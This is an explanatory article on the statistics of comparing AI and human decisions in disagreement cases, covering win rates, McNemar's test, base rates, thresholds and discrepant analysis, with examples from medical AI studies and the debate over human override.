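# Statistical traps in claims that deployed AI outperforms the humans it overrides

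## How AI and human decisions come to be compared

Hospitals, courts, employers and lenders use AI systems to make or advise on decisions that people used to make alone. Often the AI and a person judge the same case, and usually they agree. In a disagreement case, they reach different decisions, and one decision has to replace the other. That replacement is called an override. Disagreement cases appeal to researchers because they seem to allow a direct comparison, made by counting how often each party was right.

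*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) reports a count of this kind from 461 visits to an online urgent-care clinic. In the 199 visits where the AI and the doctor differed, it concludes, "AI recommendations were more often rated better quality." The trade magazine Medical Economics (2025) wrote that AI systems had "outperformed physicians", and one of the study's senior authors said in a Cedars-Sinai announcement that AI support could improve clinical decisions if clinics implement it well. Readers could easily conclude that the AI is usually right when the two differ, and so should be allowed to override the doctor.

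The same kind of count can also favor the humans. At Northwell Health, a US hospital system, an AI tool and radiologists agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans for blood clots in the lungs, according to *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026). Expert chest radiologists then served as adjudicators, deciding who had been right when the two disagreed. They sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of the disagreements, according to the respiratory-care magazine RT. The AI's win rate on disagreements, meaning the share in which it was judged right, was therefore 11.3%. By the logic of the urgent-care study, radiologists should override this tool whenever they disagree with it.

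### Who overrides whom

In the most drastic arrangement, the AI's decision replaces the human's. Utah is trying this with repeat prescriptions. A system from Doctronic handles renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, and physicians check its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 the experiment also included products from Legion, Nolla and August AI.

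While physicians review every case, each one yields two decisions to compare. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who found 31% of these handovers overcautious. The physician and the AI therefore differed in about 15% of all cases. But the physicians were judging from information that the AI had gathered, and a decision they agreed with could still be wrong. Once review stops, the AI renews prescriptions without a physician forming an opinion, so no disagreement can be recorded.

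More commonly, the AI advises and the human may reject the advice. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, studied a hospital in Budapest where radiologists could consult a fracture detector or ignore it. In this arrangement, the AI's output can be compared with the human's final decision, but that decision may already reflect the AI's advice. If a radiologist spots a fracture only because the software marked it, the case counts as an agreement. The disagreements therefore exclude cases where people found the AI's advice convincing and took it.

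That remainder also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), another study of lung-clot scans, reports that after the AI system arrived, radiologists came to reject its positive findings substantially less often. A win rate from the early months would therefore cover a quite different set of scans from a later one, even if the software had not changed.

Alternatively, a third party settles disagreements. In the UK's breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram and a panel arbitrates under local rules. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI. This arrangement leaves the best record of the three, because it includes a human decision made without seeing the AI's, the AI's own decision, and the panel's verdict. The verdict can still be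 wrong. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), an account from Google, which built the system, reports that panels overruled the AI's correct recall in 93 cases of cancer. The researchers could see this only because they had 39 months of follow-up.

If someone does establish the truth, every case falls into one of four cells:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
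|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Both right | Only the AI right |
| **AI wrong** | Only the human right | Both wrong |

In yes-or-no decisions, the AI and the human disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. In choices of diagnosis or treatment, they can also disagree when both are wrong.

### Measures and what they apply to

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a decision-maker gets right. It doesn't distinguish missed problems from false alarms, so medical studies split it into two measures. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the decision-maker catches. In February 2024 the Budapest radiologists, with the AI available, found 510 of 567 fractures, or 90%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the decision-maker correctly clears, and theirs was 96.7%. The software on its own had higher sensitivity (93.5%) and lower specificity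 (94.6%). It found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed and missed 37 that they found. The radiologists and the software had the same accuracy, 96.5%, when results were counted by patient instead of by fracture.

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition. In that February group, 405 of 959 patients had a fracture, a base rate of 42%. The base rate in breast screening is much lower. Xi and Golden give a detection rate of 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women for the AI, so the base rate is roughly 1%. Telling every woman she is clear would be about 99% accurate but would miss every cancer.

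A threshold is the level of risk at which a decision-maker acts. Two decision-makers can agree on the risk in a case and still decide differently because one has a lower threshold. The Budapest software labels a finding "Doubt" at scores from 50% up to 90% and "Positive" at 90% or above. Gurabi and colleagues counted doubtful findings as positive, which set the threshold at 50%. A threshold of 90% would have produced fewer false alarms and more missed fractures.

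A figure's reference class is the set of cases it applies to, and it is easy to lose track of. The fracture software's sensitivity was 87.8% on the hospital's November cases and 93.5% on its February cases. Gurabi and colleagues take the rise as a sign of a more robust algorithm, but they name only one version of the software. It seems more likely that the February fractures were easier to detect.

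An AI's win rate also depends on which humans it is compared with. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and about 67% of those with junior residents. A claim that the AI wins two in three disagreements would be true in this study only for the junior residents.

### Three questions that get confused

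A win rate on disagreements can pass for an answer to any of these:

1. Is the AI better than the human on all cases?
2. Is the AI better on the cases it would override?
3. Does the whole system do better if the AI may override?

An AI can be worse than the human across all cases and still deserve to override some of them. Suppose a radiologist beats a fracture detector on average, but the detector is almost never wrong when its score is above 90%. Letting it override the radiologist only above that score would help. It can also go the other way. An AI may be better on average and worse on exactly the cases where a person insists on a different answer, since the person may know something that the AI's inputs leave out. (Judges who override risk algorithms often make this argument.)

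Whether the whole system improves depends on what people do with the AI's output. In the screening research, Xi and Golden report that the AI alone was significantly more sensitive than the first human reader. But when the AI served as second reader and people arbitrated, the full workflow was only "non-inferior" to the all-human one, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. This is partly because the AI alone was compared with a single reader, while the workflow was compared with two readers and a panel. The panels' tendency to reject correct recalls probably contributed too. The workflow would still cut human reads by an estimated 46%, which may be reason enough to want it, regardless of how often the AI outperforms human readers.

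*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined how different arrangements resolve disagreements between humans and AI, using ten datasets with tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI disagreed with the human and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. People who received the AI's answer as advice switched to it in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. When a second person broke the tie without having seen any AI advice, they backed the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong.

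Rough arithmetic on these averages shows how much the arrangement matters. Of the 34 disagreement cases, always keeping the human's answer gets 13 right and always taking the AI's gets 21. Giving the AI's answer as advice gets between 17 and 18. The independent tie-breaker gets 21, the same as always taking the AI's answer, though this is an average over very different tasks. Berger and colleagues also assembled the tie-breaks from stored decisions, so their study did not test the procedure live in a clinic or office.

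### Whether people keep the right to overrule

Current rules mostly protect people's ability to override AI. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization take similar positions (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, 2026). But officials can set such protections aside. State and federal law did not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not step in (KUER, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

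The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued for deferring to AI in the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. They say AI already rivals or beats physicians at five core mental tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatments. They also argue that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it beats the two together, so keeping a human to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance."

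Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and their co-authors rely mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Where humans had outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved results, and where the AI had outperformed humans, adding a human made results worse. They blame people's distrust of algorithms and the loss of skill from relying on them. They also concede that most of the evidence of AI's superiority comes from simulated cases. Both Khoslas have a stake in the outcome, since Neal runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI.

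The meta-analysis addresses what happens when the AI is "consistently better". A hospital still has to find out whether that is true for its own patients, and it is likely to look at win rates on disagreements, among other evidence.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, rejected the essay's conclusion in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying "physicians have to be in the loop." Pozzi and colleagues argue more fully against simply deferring to the AI, because it and the clinician work from different evidence. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, who has heard the patient's fears about bleeding, prefers to watch and wait. The best answer may be a short course of treatment, which neither had proposed. Pozzi and colleagues also object to a blanket human override,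 because the rules that grant it rarely specify when to use it, and a person who overrules a correct AI can do harm.

One compromise is a second opinion. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that any conflict between an AI's diagnosis and the physician's should go to another physician. Berger and colleagues' results give the idea some support, since the tie-breaker did better than AI advice in all ten datasets. Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a clot may not have time to wait, and that the second physician may give a third answer. A second opinion also costs money, and between 22% and 49% of cases in Berger and colleagues' datasets needed the extra person.

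## What disagreement cases can and cannot show

When an AI and a doctor give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy has to come from the cases where they disagree. Those cases are therefore good evidence about which of them is more accurate. But the win rate on disagreements, which is the figure often used in headlines, is a poor guide to how large the difference in accuracy is.

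### From disagreements to a difference in accuracy

Suppose an AI and the doctors at one clinic judge the same 1,000 cases, and someone then establishes the truth about every case. Both are right in 860 cases, only the AI in 60, only the doctors in 40, and neither in 40. The AI is therefore right in 860 + 60 = 920 cases (92%) and the doctors in 860 + 40 = 900 (90%).

The 860 shared successes cancel in the subtraction. That leaves 60 − 40 = 20 cases in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. The same happens with any counts:

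> AI accuracy − human accuracy = (cases only the AI gets right − cases only the human gets right) ÷ all cases

Computer scientists use this formula too. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) applies it to two methods of writing formal specifications with a language model and calls the two kinds of case "fixes" and "breaks".

In a yes-or-no decision, those two kinds of case together make up all the disagreements. The formula can therefore be rewritten as:

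> AI accuracy − human accuracy = disagreement rate × (share of disagreements the AI gets right − share the human gets right)

At this clinic the disagreement rate is 10%, and 10% × (60% − 40%) = 2 points.

In a second clinic, both parties are right in 895 cases, only the AI in 25, only the doctor in 5, and neither in 75. The accuracies are again 92% and 90%. The AI and the doctor disagree in only 30 cases, and the AI is right in 25 of them, so its win rate is 83%, compared with 60% in the first clinic. The identity gives 3% × (83% − 17%) = 2 points. A press release about the second clinic would sound far more impressive, although the AI's lead over the doctors is the same.

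The clinics differ in how often the AI and the doctor are wrong about the same cases. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give the algebra. The share of cases that only the AI gets right equals its accuracy times the human's error rate, minus a term for how far their errors overlap beyond chance. The share that only the human gets right has the same form, with the same term subtracted. More overlap therefore removes equal numbers from both sides, which leaves the lead alone and pushes up the win rate of whoever is ahead. With accuracies fixed at 92% and 90% over 1,000 cases, the possibilities run like this:

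| Both wrong | Only the AI right | Only the human right | AI's win rate | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 56% | 2 points |
| 8 (errors independent) | 92 | 72 | 56% | 2 points |
| 40 (first clinic) | 60 | 40 | 60% | 2 points |
| 75 (second clinic) | 25 | 5 | 83% | 2 points |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 2 points |

The AI's overall lead varies just as much among real studies with similar win rates. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with paid volunteers on questions about science, long documents and deception. Its figures imply that the AI won about 76% of the questions that exactly one side got right, and it led by 19 points overall. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared Doctronic's system, which Utah later allowed to renew prescriptions, with clinicians in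 500 online visits. A reviewing physician preferred the AI's note in 35 visits and the clinician's in 9. That is a win rate of 80%, slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, but a lead of only about 5 points across all 500 visits.

Overlap can also grow because people have seen the AI's answers. Shi and colleagues gave people 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in supervising AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Unaided groups of three were right on 62.5% of them, against 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet, which won 55% of the questions that exactly one side got right. Other groups saw three candidate answers from the model first. Their accuracy hardly moved, at 61.7%, but the model's win rate rose to about 60%. These groups corrected far fewer of the model's errors and got more questions right where the model was right too. (The researchers didn't assign people to the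 groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.)

### When the arithmetic holds

The identity applies only when the correct answer is known for every disagreement case and the decision has only two options. Even then, higher accuracy makes the AI the better decision-maker only if all errors are equally serious.

A record of disagreements can't show whether the AI or the humans were more accurate unless the correct answers are known. *Position* (2026), a paper criticizing how researchers evaluate medical AI, illustrates this with 5,105 yes-or-no judgments by GPT-4.1 and pairs of clinicians. All three gave the same answer in 66.2% of cases. Even if those shared answers were all correct, the accuracy of each would depend on the remaining cases. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all of them, it would be 66.2% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. If it was right in all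 of them, it would be 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%.

Knowing who was right in some of the disagreements narrows the range of possible leads, but the range may still be wide. In the Doctronic study, the physician reviewed 97 visits where the AI and the clinician seemed to give different diagnoses. In 36 they had made the same diagnosis in different words, and in 17 the physician couldn't tell who was right. The AI's lead would be 8.6 percentage points instead of 5.2 if it was right in all 17, and 1.8 if the clinicians were. Those bounds assume that the physician's other verdicts are correct, but adjudicators also make errors.

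### Testing whether the lead is luck

A lead of 20 cases in 1,000 could be chance. The standard check is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, and it uses only the disagreement cases. If the two parties were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test asks how often fair coins would give a split at least as lopsided as the real one. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the usual large-sample formula:

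> z = (cases only the AI gets right − cases only the human gets right) ÷ √(number of disagreements)

Luck alone rarely produces a z beyond about 2 in either direction. At the first clinic, z is 20 ÷ √100 = 2.0, and fair coins would produce a split at least that uneven about 4.6% of the time. At the second, z is 20 ÷ √30 = 3.7, and fair coins would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.03% of the time.

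The second clinic therefore has much stronger evidence that its AI is more accurate than its doctors, but no evidence that its AI's lead is larger than the first clinic's. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from roughly 0 to 4 points at the first clinic and from 0.9 to 3.1 at the second, and both center on 2. The second interval is narrower because fewer disagreements mean less noise.

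Treating 92% and 90% as scores from two separate groups of patients would be a mistake, because it ignores the pairing. That calculation gives a chance of about 12% at both clinics, because their overall scores are the same. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test over that method, following a 1998 comparison by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich.

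The choice of version can matter near the conventional 5% threshold. The "exact" version gives a p-value of 5.7% for the first clinic, which many journals would count as no significant difference. Fagerland and colleagues compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios and found the exact one far too conservative. They recommend the mid-p version, a small correction to the exact one, which never exceeded its intended error rate in their scenarios. It gives 4.6% here.

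No version helps if the cases aren't independent. When 20 doctors read the same 500 images, they produce 10,000 comparisons, but an image the AI misreads counts against it 20 times.

### Testing whether an override pays

Disagreement cases can show whether overrides raise accuracy, which is a narrower question but often a more useful one in practice. When there are two options, each time a person correctly overrides the AI adds one right decision and each mistaken override removes one, so the overrides raise accuracy exactly when more than half of them are correct. The same is true when an AI overrides people. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of this for humans and AI working together. If the final decision always follows their shared answer when they agree, it is more accurate than either party alone only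 when both kinds of override are right more often than wrong.

They applied this to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In one, 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI. When the AI disagreed, the radiologists kept their own answer 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases, or 46%. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. In another, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel with a real AI tool. When the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer 1,205 times and were right in 954 of those cases, or 79%. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the AI.

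The endoscopists had some sense of when to keep their first answers. Those answers were right in 79% of the disagreements where they kept them, compared with 58% of all disagreements. The radiologists' first answers were right in 46% of the disagreements where they kept them and 44% of all disagreements, so they would have done about as well by choosing at random which answers to keep. A win rate over all disagreements can't show whether clinicians can tell when to keep their answers.

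### Scores from different sets of cases

At the first clinic the doctor is right in 40% of disagreements and 90% of all cases. Both figures are correct, but they have different reference classes. Saying that "doctors are right 40% of the time, while the AI is 92% accurate" would be misleading, because it compares the doctor's score on disagreements with the AI's score on all cases. The AI's score on disagreements is 60%. Both look worse on disagreements because these exclude the 860 cases that both got right.

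This reference-class error is easy to spot when both figures come from one small table, but harder when one comes from a hospital's disagreement log and the other from a vendor's brochure. A fair comparison uses the same cases for both figures, so it compares 60% with 40%, or 92% with 90%.

Xu and colleagues' data show how much a score can depend on which cases are counted. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of all their test questions but only 37.7% of those where it was least confident. On those hard questions, people scored 28.4% unaided and 38.3% after seeing the AI's two most likely answers. The help brought people about level with the AI on the same questions, but it would look nearly worthless if their 38.3% were compared with the AI's 68.9% on all questions.

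The online urgent-care study from Cedars-Sinai has a similar trap. Zeltzer and colleagues report that the AI did better than the doctor in 64% of 111 cases. Those 111 cases were disagreements in which adjudicators scored the two differently and rated at least one inadequate or potentially harmful. Across all 461 visits, adjudicators preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8% and the doctor's in 11.3%, and rated them equal in the rest.

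Even across all visits, the AI's advantage varied widely by symptom. For urinary symptoms, adjudicators preferred the AI in 40.8% of visits and the doctor in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%. For vaginal symptoms, they preferred each in 14.4%, though that group had only about 32 visits. Urinary symptoms made up about a fifth of visits but accounted for nearly two thirds of the AI's net advantage, so a clinic that sees mostly respiratory symptoms should expect a much smaller benefit.

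### Why the two parties' errors look opposed

Looking only at disagreements also distorts the relationship between the AI's errors and the doctor's. If the two err independently, the AI is right 92% of the time whether the doctor is right or wrong.

When the cases where the AI and the doctor agree are excluded, exactly one of them is right in each remaining case. Their errors look perfectly opposed only because of this selection. Someone who reads only the disagreements could easily conclude that the AI is especially good at catching doctors' mistakes, because every mistake the AI shared has been left out.

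The AI's catches should be measured against all of the doctor's errors, of which there are 100 at each clinic. If the AI's errors were independent of the doctor's, it would get 92 of those cases right. It gets 60 right at the first clinic and only 25 at the second, so the AI with the higher win rate catches far fewer of the doctor's errors. Combining that AI with a doctor also offers less to gain. An arbitrator who always picked the right answer when either party had it would reach 96% accuracy at the first clinic and 92.5% at the second.

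Overlap in errors seems to be normal. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and an AI model's, and 0.60 between the errors of two AI models. The correlation at the first clinic is 0.39.

### Base rates and thresholds

So far, a missed illness and a false alarm have counted as equal mistakes, which can produce absurd results when the condition is rare.

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. A human reader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity recalls 90 of the people with cancer and 495 of the 9,900 without it. A rule that labels everyone healthy finds no cancers, but it is still right in most of its disagreements with the reader. They disagree about the 585 people the reader recalls, and the rule is right about 495 of them, or 85%.

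The identity still holds. The rule is 99% accurate and the reader 94.95%, and 5.85% × (84.6% − 15.4%) gives the difference of 4.05 points. McNemar's test gives a z of nearly 17, so the rule's lead in accuracy is certainly not luck, but accuracy is a bad measure of screening.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If the same reader and the same rule were used in an emergency department where 40% of patients have the condition, the reader would flag 3,600 patients who have it and 300 who don't out of every 10,000. The rule's win rate would fall from 85% to 8%.

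A difference in thresholds can do similar damage even when both parties are sensible. Imagine an AI that ranks the people at the screening clinic by risk in exactly the same order as the reader, but has a higher threshold for recalling them. It finds 80 cancers instead of 90 and raises 198 false alarms instead of 495. They disagree about 307 people, 10 with cancer and 297 without, and the AI wins 97% of these disagreements. But it is no better than the reader at telling who is at risk. The reader could match its results exactly by becoming stricter. (Studies of bail deal with this by comparing judges and algorithms at equal release rates.)

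The remedy is to compare the parties separately among the sick and the healthy. For the rule that always says "healthy", this gives:

| | People | Disagreements | Rule right | Reader right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Without cancer | 9,900 | 495 | 495 | 0 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 585 | 495 | 90 |

The rule's win rate is 85% because it wins every disagreement about healthy patients, who account for 85% of the disagreements, and loses every disagreement about sick ones. Its sensitivity is 90 points lower than the reader's, and its specificity is 5 points higher. *Compbdt*, which describes software for comparing two diagnostic tests on the same patients, gives the traditional procedure of comparing sensitivity with one paired test, such as McNemar's, and specificity with another.

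Campagner and colleagues discuss a demanding standard that they trace to the psychologist Paul Meehl. It requires an algorithm to beat the human among both the sick and the healthy. An AI that meets it is better whatever the base rate, and however much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. Many useful systems, including the Budapest fracture software, don't meet it.

### When errors cost different amounts

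If neither party is ahead on both measures, which one is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed cancer is as bad as *k* false alarms. The reader misses 10 cancers and raises 495 false alarms, which is as bad as 10*k* + 495 false alarms. The rule that labels every case "healthy" misses all 100 cancers, which is as bad as 100*k* false alarms. The reader is better whenever *k* is above 5.5, and few people would put it that low.

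The comparison is closer for the strict AI. Its total harm is 20*k* + 198, so it beats the reader only if a missed cancer is less bad than about 30 false alarms. Reasonable people could differ on whether it is, and counting the cases where the AI and the reader disagree won't settle the question.

Every summary score implies a value of *k*, even if nobody chose it. Accuracy sets *k* at 1. The Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) in effect sets it at the number of healthy people for each sick one, which is 99 at the screening clinic and 1.5 in the emergency department. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, a study of AI mammography software, calculates sensitivity, specificity and accuracy at thresholds chosen with the Youden index and with a net-benefit measure. Net benefit, as statisticians generally use the term, makes the trade-off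 between true findings and false alarms explicit.

Some disagreements may have no effect on patients. In the Doctronic study, an AI judge found the treatment plans compatible in 496 of the 500 visits, including nearly all of those where the diagnoses seemed to differ. If that judge was right, the AI's 80% win rate on diagnosis is weak evidence about whether its patients would have fared better.

### Decisions with more than two options

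With more than two options, the AI can say bronchitis and the doctor asthma when the patient has heart failure. The doctor's share of right answers is then no longer 100% minus the AI's, and the identity needs a further term:

> AI accuracy − human accuracy = disagreement rate × (2 × AI's win rate − 1 + share of disagreements where neither or both are right)

The "both" is included because two different treatments can each be acceptable. Suppose the AI and the doctor disagree in 100 of 1,000 cases. Only the AI is right in 45 of these, only the doctor is right in 25, and neither is right in 30. The AI is then 2 points more accurate than the doctor across all 1,000 cases, since 10% × (90% − 100% + 30%) = 2%, even though its 45% win rate sounds like a loss.

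On hard questions, the extra term can outweigh the others. Xu and colleagues included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be too hard for AI models, on which GPT-5-mini scored 19.3% and people scored 12.5%. Both must have been wrong on at least 68% of these questions, and most disagreements on them were between two wrong answers.

The same thing happens in milder form at the Cedars-Sinai clinic. Adjudicators rated the AI's and the doctor's recommendations equally good, or equally bad, in at least 51 of the 199 disagreements there. They preferred the AI's more often than the doctor's, but in at most 96 cases, or 48%.

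Their four grades also leave open what should count as "right". Their cross-tabulation of scores allows the comparison to be redone with three different pass marks:

| What counts as right | AI | Doctors | AI's lead | AI's share of visits where only one was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% | 10.0 points | 68% |
| Optimal or reasonable | 86.2% | 79.2% | 7.0 points | 65% |
| Anything not potentially harmful | 97.2% | 95.4% | 1.8 points | about 75% |

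The AI leads in every row. Its share of the wins is highest in the last row, where its lead is smallest and is based on fewer than 20 visits.

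## Checking the truth only where the AI and the human disagree

Most of the arithmetic so far assumed that the right answers were known. In practice someone has to establish them by repeating tests, following patients for months or paying specialists to review the files. Since the AI and the human usually agree, most of this work would go into cases that can't show which is more accurate, so many researchers check only the disagreements. Laboratory scientists call this shortcut discrepant analysis, and they argued about it for much of the 1990s.

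### The dispute over chlamydia tests

The argument centered on chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The standard test grew the bacteria in cell culture and could miss infections. New tests amplified the bacteria's DNA and were expected to find more. But when culture is the reference, an infection that only the new test detects counts as a false alarm. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that catches 98% of true cases but appears to catch only 67.1%, purely because the test used to judge it makes errors.

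Discrepant analysis was an attempt to correct for this. It has four steps:

1. Run the new test and the old test on everyone.
2. Where the two differ, run a third test, called the resolver.
3. Where the resolver contradicts the old test, replace the old test's result with the resolver's.
4. Recalculate the new test's sensitivity and specificity against the corrected results.

Many researchers were already using the method to evaluate the DNA tests when *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) criticized it in The Lancet. Critics objected that the new test's results partly determine which specimens get rechecked.

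An invented example in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) makes the problem concrete. It has 220 people, and the last column gives the truth, which a real study wouldn't know for everyone:

| New test | Old test | People | Actually have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
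| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The tests disagree about nine people, and a perfect resolver finds that the new test is right about eight of them. After these corrections, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition, or 97.8%. In fact, 51 people have the condition and the new test detects 44 of them, or 86.3%. Both tests missed six people, who were never rechecked because the tests agreed about them. The uncorrected comparison with the old test gives 90.9%, which is closer to the true figure.

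The corrections can also only turn disagreements into agreements. In this example, agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA points out that agreement would improve even if the resolver were a coin flip.

The method's defenders thought its bias might be smaller than the bias it removed. An example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people have chlamydia, and culture detects 350 of them. The new test detects 90% of the infections that culture found and 90% of those it missed, and it never gives a false positive. Researchers retest only the people who are positive on the new test and negative by culture, and the retest is always correct.

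| Culture's false alarms | True sensitivity of the new test | Judged against culture | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| 48 among 9,500 uninfected people | 90% | 79% | 84% |

If culture raises no false alarms, comparing the new test with culture correctly estimates the share of infections the new test finds. Discrepant analysis makes that estimate too high, because it adds the 135 infections that only the new test found but leaves out the 15 that both tests missed. If culture wrongly flags 48 people whom the new test correctly clears, the comparison with culture counts them as infections the new test missed. Discrepant analysis is then more accurate than that comparison, though its estimate is still too low.

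Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, reached a similar conclusion for the real chlamydia tests. The error in specificity was small, and generally smaller than the error from relying on culture. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the method usually makes the new test look better than it is. The size of the bias depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on the share of abnormal specimens. A low share particularly affects the sensitivity estimate. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the corrected figure can be more or less biased than the uncorrected one.

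In nonbinding guidance on tests with a yes-or-no result, the FDA calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution" and says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements. Researchers have to check the disagreements, and at least some of the agreements, against a reference standard, meaning the best available way of establishing who has the condition. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended.

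Laboratories still retest only the samples on which two tests disagree. The *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement rose to 95.3% after retesting, although 34 of the 62 discrepancies remained unresolved. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles this better by reporting the retests without changing the original performance figures.

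### Wrong levels, right gap

Discrepant analysis distorts the comparison between an AI and a human less than it distorts the measured accuracy of either. In the first clinic from the 1,000-case example, if someone settles all 100 disagreements correctly and assumes that the 900 agreements were right, the AI's accuracy comes out at 96% instead of 92%, and the doctors' at 94% instead of 90%. Both are 4 points too high because 40 shared errors now count as successes, but the AI's lead is still 2 points.

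Checking only the disagreements exaggerates the AI's lead when that lead is expressed as a proportion. The AI makes 80 errors to the doctors' 100, a fifth fewer, but with the shared errors hidden it seems to make 40 to their 60, a third fewer. The distortion is much worse in the FDA's example, where the new test makes 8 errors and the old one 15, but discrepant analysis finds only 1 and 8. An advertisement could claim that the new test cuts errors by seven-eighths, when it cuts them by about half.

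The gap in sensitivity is also unreliable. In the FDA's example, the disagreements correctly show that the new test catches four more people with the condition than the old one does. But the size of the gap also depends on the total number of people with the condition. The true total is 51, which makes the gap 7.8 percentage points, but discrepant analysis puts the total at 46, which raises the gap to 8.7.

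If a perfect resolver settles every disagreement, it shows which test is right more often and, within the study's own sample, by how much. When one test is right in eight disagreements and the other in one, among 220 people, the first is 3.2 percentage points more accurate, regardless of how often both were wrong when they agreed. The FDA's warning that "you cannot quantify how much more" is therefore too strict for accuracy in the sample, but it holds for ratios of errors, for differences in sensitivity and specificity, and for any other group of patients.

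### When the adjudicator is wrong

All of this assumes that the resolver is always right. In studies of AI and doctors, the resolver is usually another doctor reading the notes, who can be wrong about the patient for the same reasons as the first doctor. According to the FDA, a resolver that isn't a reference standard provides "little or no useable information" about how well the new test performs. That seems too harsh for a careful panel of experts, but a lot depends on the kind of errors they make.

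At the first clinic, the AI is right in 60 disagreements and the doctors in 40. Suppose the adjudicator gets a fifth of each group wrong. Then 12 of the AI's correct answers are credited to the doctors and 8 of the doctors' to the AI, so the count becomes 56 to 44 and the gap shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.2. Errors that are equally common in both directions always shrink the gap on average, to zero if the adjudicator guesses, so they can hide a lead but don't tend to create one.

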